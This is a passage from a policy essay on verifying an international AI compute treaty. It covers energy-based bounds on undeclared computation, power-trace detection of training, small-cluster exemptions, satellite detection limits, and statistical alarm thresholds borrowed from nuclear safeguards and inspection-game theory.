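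Seismologists could calibrate a nuclear test site because its rock stayed the same, but the conversion factor for computation depends on the operator's workload, which can change at any time.

### The size of the gap

Kimpson and colleagues express the ambiguity as a ratio they call β. The numerator is the largest amount of undeclared computation that an energy reading cannot rule out. The denominator is the machine's declared capacity, which is the computation it could do in the same period at its published peak speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the machine could have done undeclared computation equal to a tenth of that capacity and still be consistent with the energy reading. β can exceed 1 because operations in a shorter number format run faster than those in the declared one.

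The inspectors raise an alarm only if honest work could not explain the energy reading. The following example uses the A100 measurements for a chip that is declared to be working at 42% of its capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second:

1. The declared work needs at least 144 watts and at most 287, a difference of 143 watts.
2. The overhead is uncertain by another 41 watts, so up to 184 watts may have no verified explanation.
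3. The cheapest operations that the researchers measured cost 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could pay for about 361 trillion of them a second.
4. That is 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity of 312 trillion operations a second.

The machine also needs enough free time for the extra operations, and at 42% utilisation it has just enough. At higher utilisation it has less free time, and at lower utilisation the declared work leaves less energy unexplained. The worst case is therefore a β of 1.16, so a power meter alone cannot rule out undeclared work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity.

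This rule resolves all uncertainty about the energy per operation in the operator's favor, so it almost never flags an honest operator, but it misses violations at a very high rate.

The figure of 1.16 is deliberately conservative. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the undeclared work are all at their most misleading at the same moment, which may be impossible on a real machine. With the speeds the researchers achieved in practice instead of the published peaks, it would be 0.91. They also ran pairs of workloads that drew the same energy even though one included extra computation, equal to as much as 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore probably between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is large for a treaty.

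### What narrows it

Inspectors can do better if they have information beyond the meter readings. The table gives the values of β that Kimpson and colleagues calculate as they add conditions one at a time. The last column applies their formula to the data centre with 1,000 A100s, whose operator declares 3.4 × 10²³ operations in 30 days, or 42% of capacity. This assumes that the results for one chip also hold for a thousand, which Kimpson and colleagues do not claim.

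| What the inspectors know or assume | Worst-case β | Largest total that fits the reading |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Also its energy per operation, from re-running it | 0.34 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Also that any undeclared work resembles a language model's calculations | 0.071 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Also that the overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 | 3.8 × 10²³ |

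In the first row, an operator who declares a third of the strictest cap might have exceeded it. In the last row, the actual total can be at most about 11% higher than declared, which is better than the accuracy the EU asks of developers. That difference, 3.9 × 10²² operations, is still almost four times the level at which Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin. The tightest conditions could therefore protect the cap of 10²⁴ in this data centre, but even they could not rule out a smaller run.

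In the second row, the inspectors repeat the declared work on their own chips and measure its energy. They must allow for differences between their hardware and the operator's, which the study assumes are 0.05 picojoules per operation. Four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2 or 3%, so this assumption is plausible for identical chips. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between chips from different makers, β would rise from 0.34 to about 0.54.

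The inspectors must also know the clock speed of the operator's chip, because the voltage rises with it. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock is ready for use, although an antenna beside the rack might eventually work. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1 and re-running the work achieves almost nothing.

The largest remaining improvement comes from assuming that undeclared operations use at least as much energy as those in a real language model. The lowest-energy operations in the study multiplied zeros, which is useless. When the researchers measured part of a real language model processing text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much, so the same unexplained energy could power only a fifth as many operations. The assumption seems reasonable if the treaty covers only the training of language models, but the researchers measured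 just two configurations and warn that other useful work could use less energy per operation. A milder assumption, that undeclared work uses 16-bit numbers as training normally does, reduces β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the inspectors have also re-run the declared work.

For the last row, the researchers left out the very low overhead of a chip that has not yet started work, because the chip in question is busy. That reduced the uncertainty in the overhead from 41 watts to 31. Overhead then accounts for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty. If inspectors could measure the overhead directly, β would fall to about 0.03.

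All these figures come from one chip model, the A100, which dates from 2020. The researchers read the energy from a counter on the chip, with an assumed error of 5%, whereas an inspector's meter would sit outside and also record cooling and losses in the power supply. That would make β larger, as would changes in voltage, which the experiments did not cover. But the calculation uses only the total energy and ignores how power varies from second to second. Real chips can't change their power use arbitrarily, so modeling those limits could rule out some explanations that fit the total.

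The method also assumes that the declared work took place, so it depends on the sampling described above. A meter registers everything the chip executes, including the repeated calculations that the EU lets developers leave out, so a treaty would have to specify whether its cap includes them.

For now, power readings are a weak check on the amount of computation. The value of 0.059 depends on better instruments and some favourable assumptions, so negotiators should not treat it as the accuracy of an existing method.

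### Telling training from other work

Power readings are more useful for finding out what kind of work a data centre does than for measuring its total computation. If a data centre has declared that it only runs finished models for users (inference), inspectors need to know whether any large training run is taking place, not how much computation the site does in total.

In April 2026, Ansari found no published study that gave a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Two studies later that year gave one. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a whole facility's power use. In the other, Kimpson measured the current flowing into a single H200 GPU for 23.4 hours.

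| Test | Training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated facility, five-minute readings, no attempt to hide | at least 96% | 1% of readings |
| Simulated facility, one day, most effective attempt to hide | at least 87% of runs | 0.1% of runs |
| One H200, five-second readings, including attempts to hide | at least 99.9% of readings | 0.6% while generating text, 0.1% while idle |

The simulated detector detects training from regular swings in a facility's power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, and the facility's power rises and falls with them. Inference has no such regular pattern. To capture the swings, the meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Long averages are best for measuring total energy, but they would smooth out the swings.

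A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period would produce almost three false alarms a day at an honest data centre. Judging a whole day at once is much better. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day, a treaty organisation that watched 100 honest data centres would get a false alarm about once every ten days. It could investigate that many, especially if an alarm led to questions first, as a discrepancy did under the CFE Treaty.

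Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might try to defeat the detector. The most effective one went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute readings but in at most 13% of day-long runs. In small-scale experiments, it also forced the operator to use 93 to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. The extra computation takes more time and energy, both of which would benefit a treaty.

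These results come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has yet confirmed them with a meter at a real one. In the simulation, the main training run used 90% of the computing power and eight smaller training jobs shared the rest. The researchers treated the smaller jobs as innocent background, but some of them might be covered by a treaty with a monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. The detector also responds to any load with a similar rhythm, even if it isn't training.

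Kimpson's measurements come from a single H200 chip running a very small model, with 168 million parameters. His detector learns what permitted work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. Running continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, though a single alarm is a poor basis for an estimate. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips or demand stronger evidence before acting.

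The monitor's main weakness is its reliance on the recording of permitted work it learns from. When one incomplete recording set the alarm threshold too high, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms that would have revealed the fault. Inspectors can catch this failure by testing the monitor on known training. The faulty version flagged only 0.17% of it, while the working version flagged all of it.

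Kimpson also summarises two earlier experiments from 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a chip's current with 97% accuracy. Detection fell to 48% against the hardest disguised workloads, but a second test restored it to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% accuracy with readings from the chips' own sensors, but detection fell to 43% against the hardest disguises. Accuracy combines false alarms and missed detections in one number, so a treaty could not base an alarm threshold on it.

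None of these detectors measures how much training took place, but a reliable one would lower the maximum that inspectors calculate from the number of chips. If the 1,000 A100s trained on only 10 of the 30 days, the maximum for 16-bit training falls from 8.1 × 10²³ to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The lower figure depends on the number of chips, their peak speed and the detector's ability to recognise the 20 days without training, but not on the energy per operation.

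## Small-cluster exemptions and undeclared data centres

Inspectors can attach a power meter or re-run declared work only at sites they know about, so a compute treaty also needs rules for chips elsewhere. It has to exempt clusters below some size, because nobody can inspect every office with a server in the basement. But outside observers may be unable to find clusters much larger than that. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, while satellites can reliably find only those above about 10,000.

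### What 16 chips can do

Scher and colleagues would allow clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Smaller clusters would be exempt under a de minimis allowance. Sixteen H100s fit in two eight-chip servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also limits an exempt cluster's memory to 1,280 GB. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast enough links, or work together over a network.

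Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many and partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find. They also wanted an exempt cluster to be too slow to complete a prohibited training run.

At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s working with 16-bit numbers perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 2 × 10²³ a year. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' peak speed. Their draft counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so on their assumptions the cluster reaches every limit 2.5 times as fast.

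| Limit in the draft | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, monitoring begins | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP, further training of older models prohibited | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, all training prohibited | 5 years | 2 years |

The exemption protects the 10²⁴ FLOP limit fairly well, since few developers would wait years for one model, but it does not protect the limits of 10²² and 10²³. Scher and colleagues accept that people could pass 10²² FLOP on undeclared chips, but they do not mention the 10²³ limit when they explain the number 16. They suggest that the exemption might have to fall to 8 chips, but that would only double the times in the table. On their assumptions, even a single H100 would pass 10²² FLOP in 117 days.

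The exemption also allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, 16 chips could do what had taken 144. This is one reason their draft restricts research as well as chips.

### Limiting total holdings

If the exemption limited only the number of chips at each site, a company could own 16,000 chips and keep 16 in each of 1,000 buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that research on training over slow connections is making it easier to spread a run across many small sites.

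The draft prohibits owners from splitting up a larger cluster to escape monitoring, moving exempt chips between sites to defeat it, or networking them into a cluster above the limit. Enforcing these rules requires evidence of what the owners did. An inspector who finds 16 chips in each of five buildings must show that the chips worked together or came from a larger cluster. If the limit applied to each owner, the inspector would only have to show who owned the chips.

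A limit on ownership alone would leave a gap, because most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. The 16-chip limit should therefore cover all the chips a person or company owns, rents or controls, including through subsidiaries.

A country's exempt chips also need a combined limit, as small sources do in a national emissions inventory. This would stop the exempt stock from growing without scrutiny, though no realistic limit would make pooling those chips harmless, because about 80 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 10²⁴ operations in a year.

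### What satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers but may cover only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on small buildings, so a data centre that has them stands out. Smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses.

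The table combines their descriptions with the training times that Scher and colleagues calculate for 8-bit numbers. The smallest cluster's power is scaled down from that of the larger ones.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | cooling equipment unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
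| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 2 years | nothing distinctive |

The figure of 10 MW is based on one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence that it can't find small data centres, because a program that found half of them would still miss all four about one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

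Electricity records are of limited help in finding undeclared data centres. A power company can easily see a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. At 0.1 MW, a data centre's load looks like that of an ordinary business, of which there are millions. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in the records.

These limits rest on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more confident and expect intelligence services to be able to find sites of around 10,000, but say it is unclear whether they could find sites of 1,000.

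### Counting the world's chips

Another approach is to compare the number of chips in the world with the number accounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner and identified the facilities that hold 15%.

Epoch AI's pages suggest two corrections. The 20.2 million figure counts H100-equivalents, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. The 15% appears to be out of date. It matches Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. Its later analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, puts the share at 26% on 31 March 2026, or 5.2 million out of 20.2 million.

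The other 74% is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites. But Epoch AI says it finds these mainly through company announcements, news reports and existing databases, so it would probably miss a large site that nobody had mentioned in public.

Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents not traced to a particular company, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million to other owners. These other owners include some well-known ones, such as Tesla, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that about a million chips are unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is 100 times the size that satellites can find. It is also uncertain, because Epoch AI says its data do not cover all chip ownership. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into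 China.

This kind of global estimate has the same weakness as the annual plutonium balance at a large plant. Suppose the total of 20.2 million has a standard deviation of only 1% (an invented figure), or about 200,000. By the 3.29σ rule, inspectors could reliably detect only shortages above about 660,000. To detect 10,000 missing chips, they would need a standard deviation of about 0.015%.

Unlike plutonium powder, chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so a complete register should balance exactly. The draft requires each country to register the chips in its covered clusters and update the list at least every 90 days. A broken chip stays on the list until inspectors certify its destruction.

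Exempt chips do not have to be on the register. A country that could not account for 5,000 chips could therefore claim to have sold them in small lots to exempt owners, and inspectors would have trouble disproving it. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and every sale but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once the large clusters are declared. This seems a mistake, because an exempt owner could be free from inspections and still have to report its chips' serial numbers.

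### A gap of several hundredfold

The smallest clusters that satellites can find have 10,000 chips, 625 times the 16-chip threshold. If someone managed to conceal a site of 100,000 chips, it would be more than 6,000 times the threshold. A data centre just too small for satellites to find could complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day.

Chip tracking and human sources have to cover this gap. Tracking is most promising for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need, so a treaty organisation could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Hidden data centres would then have to rely on chips made before the treaty. New chips would soon outnumber these older chips, but Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number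 of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

For existing chips, investigators would need sales records, interviews and informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six main layers of verification, three of which are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. It treats satellite images only as a supplement. It warns that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a hidden site with 100 staff would have about an 87% chance of exposure within a year, but one with 10 staff only about 18%. Human sources therefore also become less effective as sites get smaller.

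Scher and colleagues propose a timetable for finding existing clusters, starting with the largest:

| Clusters above | Found by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | year 2 | 2 years |

At each size listed, the authorities' deadline for finding an undeclared cluster comes just before the cluster could finish a prohibited run. Between those sizes, a cluster could finish before the deadline. For example, a cluster of 900 chips would need only 13 days, but the authorities would have until day 100 to find it.

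### Whether to raise the threshold

Some of this difficulty would disappear if the treaty ignored everything that outsiders cannot see. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent. As Scher and colleagues mention, it left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An unenforceable limit restricts honest parties more than dishonest ones, and each side may suspect the other of breaking it. Searching for pairs of servers would also take inspectors into universities and small businesses. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that verification does not intrude on smaller ones.

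But the cap on training would have to rise too, because a treaty that ignored sites of 10,000 chips could hardly enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that such a site could pass in 28 hours. In a year, at 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the same site could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Satellites alone could therefore enforce a cap no lower than about 10²⁶ FLOP. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, then in about four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as one of 10²⁶ does today, and the parties would again need to find much smaller sites.

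Other proposals set intermediate thresholds. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would require licences from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000. Both thresholds are still well below the size of cluster that satellites can find.

A low threshold is also useful when inspectors learn of a site in some other way. If an informant leads them to 5,000 undeclared chips, the site clearly violates a treaty with a 16-chip exemption. With a 10,000-chip exemption, the site would be allowed, and inspectors would have to prove what the chips had been used for.

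As a compromise, Scher and colleagues suggest starting with a high threshold and lowering it as intelligence services get better at finding clusters. They concede that this would give governments more time to hide chips. Setting the lower threshold from the start seems better, provided that exempt chips are registered and nobody claims that satellites can verify it. A government deciding whether to join should assume that a rival could hide several thousand chips. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 5,000 hidden chips could exceed the 10²⁴ cap about 150-fold within a year, so satellites alone would not be adequate verification by the standard of military significance.

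## Setting the tolerance against slow, deliberate excess

Even if inspectors knew about every data centre, they would still have to decide how high a reading must be before they act. A cap on a single training run and an annual allowance need different thresholds, because one excessive run can do all the harm at once, whereas a party with an annual allowance can exceed it slightly every year. Carmakers used up the margins in their emissions tests, so the tolerance should also be effective against a party that knows the rule and plans around it. The danger levels, allowances and values of σ in this section's examples are invented.

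### A cap on a single training run

Suppose governments believe a training run becomes dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors can estimate a run's total with a σ of 15% of the cap. The governments accept a 5% chance of a false alarm for a run exactly at the cap, and want a 95% chance of detecting a run at the dangerous level. By the 3.29σ rule, the dangerous level must be at least 49% above the cap, so the cap can be no higher than about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with an alarm line at 8.35 × 10²⁴.

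The gap between the cap and the dangerous level is a guard band, and better measurement narrows it. The cap could be 8.6 × 10²⁴ with a σ of 5%, but would have to be 5.0 × 10²⁴ with a σ of 30%. If the error grows in proportion to the run, as it would if inspectors misjudged the chips' utilisation, the 49% becomes 66% and the cap falls from 6.7 to 6.0 × 10²⁴.

Negotiators might prefer to write the more generous figure of 10²⁵ FLOP into the treaty and have inspectors raise the alarm at 8.35 × 10²⁴. A developer that used its full legal limit would then set off the alarm 95% of the time. To avoid this, it would have to stay at 6.7 × 10²⁴, so it would gain nothing from the higher limit. Inspectors would be worse off, because they would be accusing developers that had kept to the treaty. An informant's log of a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would prove a breach only if the guard band were built into the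 cap itself.

Governments could also trust each party to leave its own margin below a cap of 10²⁵. Iran could have left such a margin with its heavy water, but it let the stock rise to exactly 130.0 tonnes, which was the limit.

If developers complete 20 runs a year at exactly the cap, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so an alarm should lead to an investigation before any penalty.

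### An annual allowance

Now suppose that each party may use 100 units of training compute a year, inspectors measure the total with a σ of 10, and one party takes 108 every year. If the inspectors test each year separately, the calculation goes as follows:

1. As in the first example of a limit of 100, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the alarm line at about 116.5.
2. The party at 108 crosses it only when the error exceeds +8.5 units, which happens in 20% of years.
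3. A party at exactly 100 gets through nine years without a false alarm with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%. It therefore has a 37% chance of at least one.

Over the nine years, the inspectors would have an 86% chance of flagging the party at 108 at least once. But a single flag is weak evidence of cheating if more than a third of honest parties are also flagged at least once. The inspectors could cut the false-alarm risk over the nine years to 5% by raising the yearly line to 125.3, but they would then have only a 32% chance of catching the cheater.

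They do much better by adding up the readings:

1. The allowance for nine years is 900, and the cheater takes 972.
2. Random errors partly cancel, so σ for the total is 10 × √9, or 30.
3. The alarm line is 900 + 1.645 × 30, or about 949.
4. The cheater's true total is 0.755σ above that line, so the inspectors catch it 77% of the time.

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, explain why the total is the right thing to test. They consider a nuclear operator who wants to remove a fixed amount of material and can spread the theft over several periods. The inspector's best test uses only the sum of the balances, and its detection probability is

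Φ(M / σ_total − 1.645)

where M is the whole amount taken and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. Here M is 72 and σ_total is 30, which gives the same 77%.

"Best" means that no other test guarantees a higher probability of detection whatever schedule the operator chooses. If the errors are independent and equally large in every period, the operator's best schedule is to exceed the limit by the same amount each time, as the party at 108 does. If a party took all 72 extra units in one year, a yearly test would almost certainly catch it, but the nine-year total would catch it only 77% of the time, so inspectors need a yearly alarm as well.

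The result depends heavily on the kind of error. Suppose half of the error variance is systematic, so that the random and systematic parts each have a σ of about 7.1. Over nine years, the random part grows to 7.1 × 3, or 21 units, and the systematic part to 7.1 × 9, or 64, for a combined σ of 67. The alarm line rises to 1,010, which is above the cheater's true total, and the chance of catching the cheater falls from 77% to 28%.

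| Years | Honest party flagged at least once by yearly tests | Cheater caught by total, all error random | Cheater caught by total, half the variance systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 19% | 48% | 26% |
| 9 | 37% | 77% | 28% |
| 16 | 56% | 94% | 29% |

The last column never gets much higher, because the systematic error grows as fast as the excess. Even after a century of readings, the inspectors would catch this party only about 30% of the time. If they wrongly treated all the error as random and left the alarm threshold at 949, they would flag an honest party 23% of the time. They would gain far more from calibrating their instruments against an independent method than from waiting for more readings.

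### Page's cumulative-sum test

A test on the nine-year total gives no result until the ninth year. The statistician E. S. Page published an alternative in 1954, which quality inspectors use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. They keep a running score and update it after every reading:

new score = old score + reading − (allowance + K)

If the result is negative, they reset the score to zero, and they raise the alarm when the score exceeds a level H. K is usually half the excess they want to detect, so K is 4 units here. The example uses an H of 30 and invented readings for the party that takes 108.

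| Year | Reading | Reading − 104 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | +9 | 9 |
| 2 | 101 | −3 | 6 |
| 3 | 114 | +10 | 16 |
| 4 | 110 | +6 | 22 |
| 5 | 99 | −5 | 17 |
| 6 | 115 | +11 | 28 |
| 7 | 112 | +8 | 36, alarm |

None of these readings would have crossed the yearly line of 116.5.

This test has no fixed end, so statisticians describe it by its average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm, rather than by a single false-alarm probability. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) shows that if both sides discount the future, inspectors can choose a test by comparing just two run lengths, one for a compliant party and one for a violator. By a standard approximation, a K of 4 and an H of 30 give a compliant party a false alarm about once in 74 years and catch the party at 108 after about seven and a half years on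 average. A yearly alarm line with the same false-alarm rate would take almost 13 years to catch that party. A party that suddenly jumped to 130 would very probably set off Page's alarm within two years.

Resetting the score to zero prevents a party from saving up unused allowance. A party that used 90 a year for five years and then 110 a year for five would use exactly its ten-year allowance, but its score would rise by about 6 a year in the second half. The reset is an advantage only if the treaty's limit is meant to apply to each year separately.

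The test itself allows some excess, since a party that takes 104 units a year goes unnoticed for about 17 years on average. If the instrument reads 7 units too high every year, even an honest party sets off the alarm after about nine years.

*Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, from Los Alamos, compares tests run at fixed intervals with tests run as the data arrive, such as Page's. In *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data*, Burr and Hamada (2014) apply a version of Page's test to slow diversion of nuclear material. Errors in successive balances are related because one period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, and one of their two methods first needs an estimate of that relationship. Compute inspectors would need a similar estimate if they used the same sensors or assumed the same utilisation every year.

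### A party that knows the rule

A statistician tests whether the data are consistent with compliance. In an inspection game, the inspected party can also influence the data to hide a violation. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the study of these games to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s.

The simplest version compares what a party gains and loses. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 1 to it, a detected one costs it *b*, and a false alarm costs it *h*. If the false-alarm probability is α, compliance pays at least as well as cheating when

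detection probability ≥ (1 + hα) / (1 + b)

If *b* is 6 and false alarms do the party no harm, a detection probability of 14% is enough. If false alarms harm it as much as true ones, it gains less from complying, so inspectors need a slightly higher probability.

Meeting this condition does not guarantee compliance if the inspector is free to change its test. If the party always complied, the inspector would have no reason to raise alarms, and cheating would become safe again. In Avenhaus and Zamir's model, each side therefore has to be unpredictable, and the party cheats some of the time even under heavy penalties. In Avenhaus and Okada's model, the inspector instead announces its test beforehand and sticks to it. Under their assumptions, the party then complies because it knows that the inspector will apply the test and that cheating would leave it worse off.

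An inspector's reluctance to accuse can also make cheating more likely. Avenhaus and Zamir calculate what happens as alarms, including justified ones, become more unpleasant for the inspector. In one set of results, an alarm goes from being a tenth as bad for the inspector as an undetected violation to nine-tenths as bad. The false-alarm rate stays close to 15%, but the probability that the party cheats rises from 6% to 84%. A treaty organisation that dreads diplomatic rows might have this problem unless it commits itself to a rule in advance.

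These models suit plutonium better than computation because they assume that an operator gains nothing from less than a critical amount and nothing more from exceeding it. An AI developer can probably use every extra unit of computation.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a problem closer to that of the party at 108. The firms in a cartel agree to restrict output to keep the price high. No firm can see what the others produce, only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel. An extra unit of output earns a firm more money now but raises the risk of setting off that competition, and the rule works if these two effects balance.

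If a cartel's agreement works, no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. Although every firm knows that nobody was to blame, they must go through with the price war because a firm that expected forgiveness would overproduce the next time. Likewise, if the parties to a treaty excuse every high reading they cannot explain, the alarm line will not deter them from exceeding the limit.

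Treaty inspectors have an important advantage over the firms in Green and Porter's model, which cannot single out a suspect. Inspectors know whose reading was high and can investigate, so they need not punish on the reading alone. But the model assumes a stable industry whose firms expect to deal with each other for a long time. I think the strongest objection to relying on trigger strategies for AI is that a government hoping for a decisive lead from one forbidden model has little reason to fear what happens afterwards.

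In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson consider rival states that want to slow an arms race but face deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, misinterpretation, and problems of control, which might include a government that cannot fully control its own agencies. All of these make retaliation risky. Suppose two compliant parties each face a 5% annual false-alarm rate, and each responds to an alarm about the other by exceeding its own allowance. The other then sees a real excess and has grounds to respond. The chance that a false alarm starts this cycle of retaliation within nine years is 60%.

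### Harsh penalties and wide bands

A severe penalty can deter a party even if inspectors seldom detect a violation, so inspectors can move the alarm line further from the limit and accuse fewer honest parties. The size of the penalty needed follows from Green and Porter's balance between gain and risk. In the annual example, with the line at 116.5, taking one extra unit raises the chance of an alarm by about one percentage point, so the penalty must be worth about 97 units to cancel the gain. The table repeats the calculation for other alarm lines.

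| Alarm line | False alarms per honest year | Penalty needed, in units | Average yearly cost to an honest party | Same cost if readings are 8 units too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 16% | 41 | 6.6 | 17 |
| 116.5 | 5% | 97 | 4.9 | 19 |
| 123.3 | 1% | 375 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 130.9 | 0.1% | 2,970 | 3.0 | 33 |

According to the fourth column, honest parties should prefer the rarest and harshest punishment. An extreme reading is much better evidence of cheating than a slightly high one. Pearce (1992), quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), argues more generally that punishing more outcomes more mildly is usually wasteful, because the wider set of outcomes has a "poorer ability to discriminate between good and bad behavior".

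Avenhaus and Zamir's numerical results follow this pattern. As the operator's penalty for an alarm rises from 0.4 to 6 times the value of an undetected diversion, the inspector's false-alarm rate falls from 50% to 2%, and the share of diversions the inspector misses rises from 14% to 84%. The operator diverts in 41% of cases, down from 87%. But the chance that a diversion occurs and goes undetected rises with the penalty from 12% to a peak of 38%, then falls slightly.

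The case for harsh penalties also depends on the instrument having no hidden bias. The last column of the table assumes that the instrument reads 8 units too high and nobody knows. The order of the penalties then reverses, and the harshest one burdens an honest party most. American seismologists worked with a far larger bias for years.

The bottom row has other problems. Inspectors would need a very large number of readings to confirm that an error of three standard deviations occurs only once in a thousand. The penalty of 2,970 units also equals about 30 years of the whole allowance, and no government would accept that for one reading. The penalty would not deter anyone who doubted that the other parties would impose it.

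A fixed penalty does not deter a large excess either. A party that faces a penalty of 41 units gains by taking 60 extra, even if doing so is certain to trigger the alarm. The penalty therefore has to grow with the excess. Green and Porter mention a similar variant, in which the length of the price war depends on how far the price has fallen.

### Responding in steps

Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous evidence about AI computing. Inspectors would ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, they could demand that the party turn off its chips while they investigate. The parties could also impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability, to deter a party from building up a serious violation out of several ambiguous ones.

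A cheap first step lets inspectors use a narrow band without punishing many honest parties. Suppose they query every reading above 110 and follow each query with an inspection whose error is independent, with a σ of 3 and a 5% false-alarm rate. They would query an honest party in 16% of years but wrongly find against it in only 0.8%. They would query the party at 108 in 42% of years and confirm its excess in 36%, whereas a single yearly test would detect it in 20%.

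This approach depends on the inspection's errors being independent of those in the original measurement. If the inspection reuses the operator's utilisation figure, it will repeat any error in that figure. The process also takes time, and a party might learn that it can stall for years by answering queries. It would help to set a deadline for each step and move automatically to the next if the party does not cooperate. Partial penalties would still be hard to justify to a party that may have done nothing wrong.

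### Deductions, burdens of proof and secrecy

The parties could instead deduct any excess from the next year's allowance. With an annual allowance of 100, a reading of 108 would leave 92 for the following year. If the party used 108 again, the deduction would grow to 16, and after nine years at that level it would be about 72. The deduction equals the running total of the excess, so a small, steady excess becomes harder to excuse each year.

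If the deduction works in only one direction, however, a party that always uses its full remaining allowance loses about 4 units a year to random error. Crediting low readings as well would cancel this loss on average, but it would also let parties save up for a large run. A more basic objection is that deductions let a party exceed the limit when computation is most useful and accept a smaller allowance later, when it no longer matters, or leave the treaty before the deduction applies.

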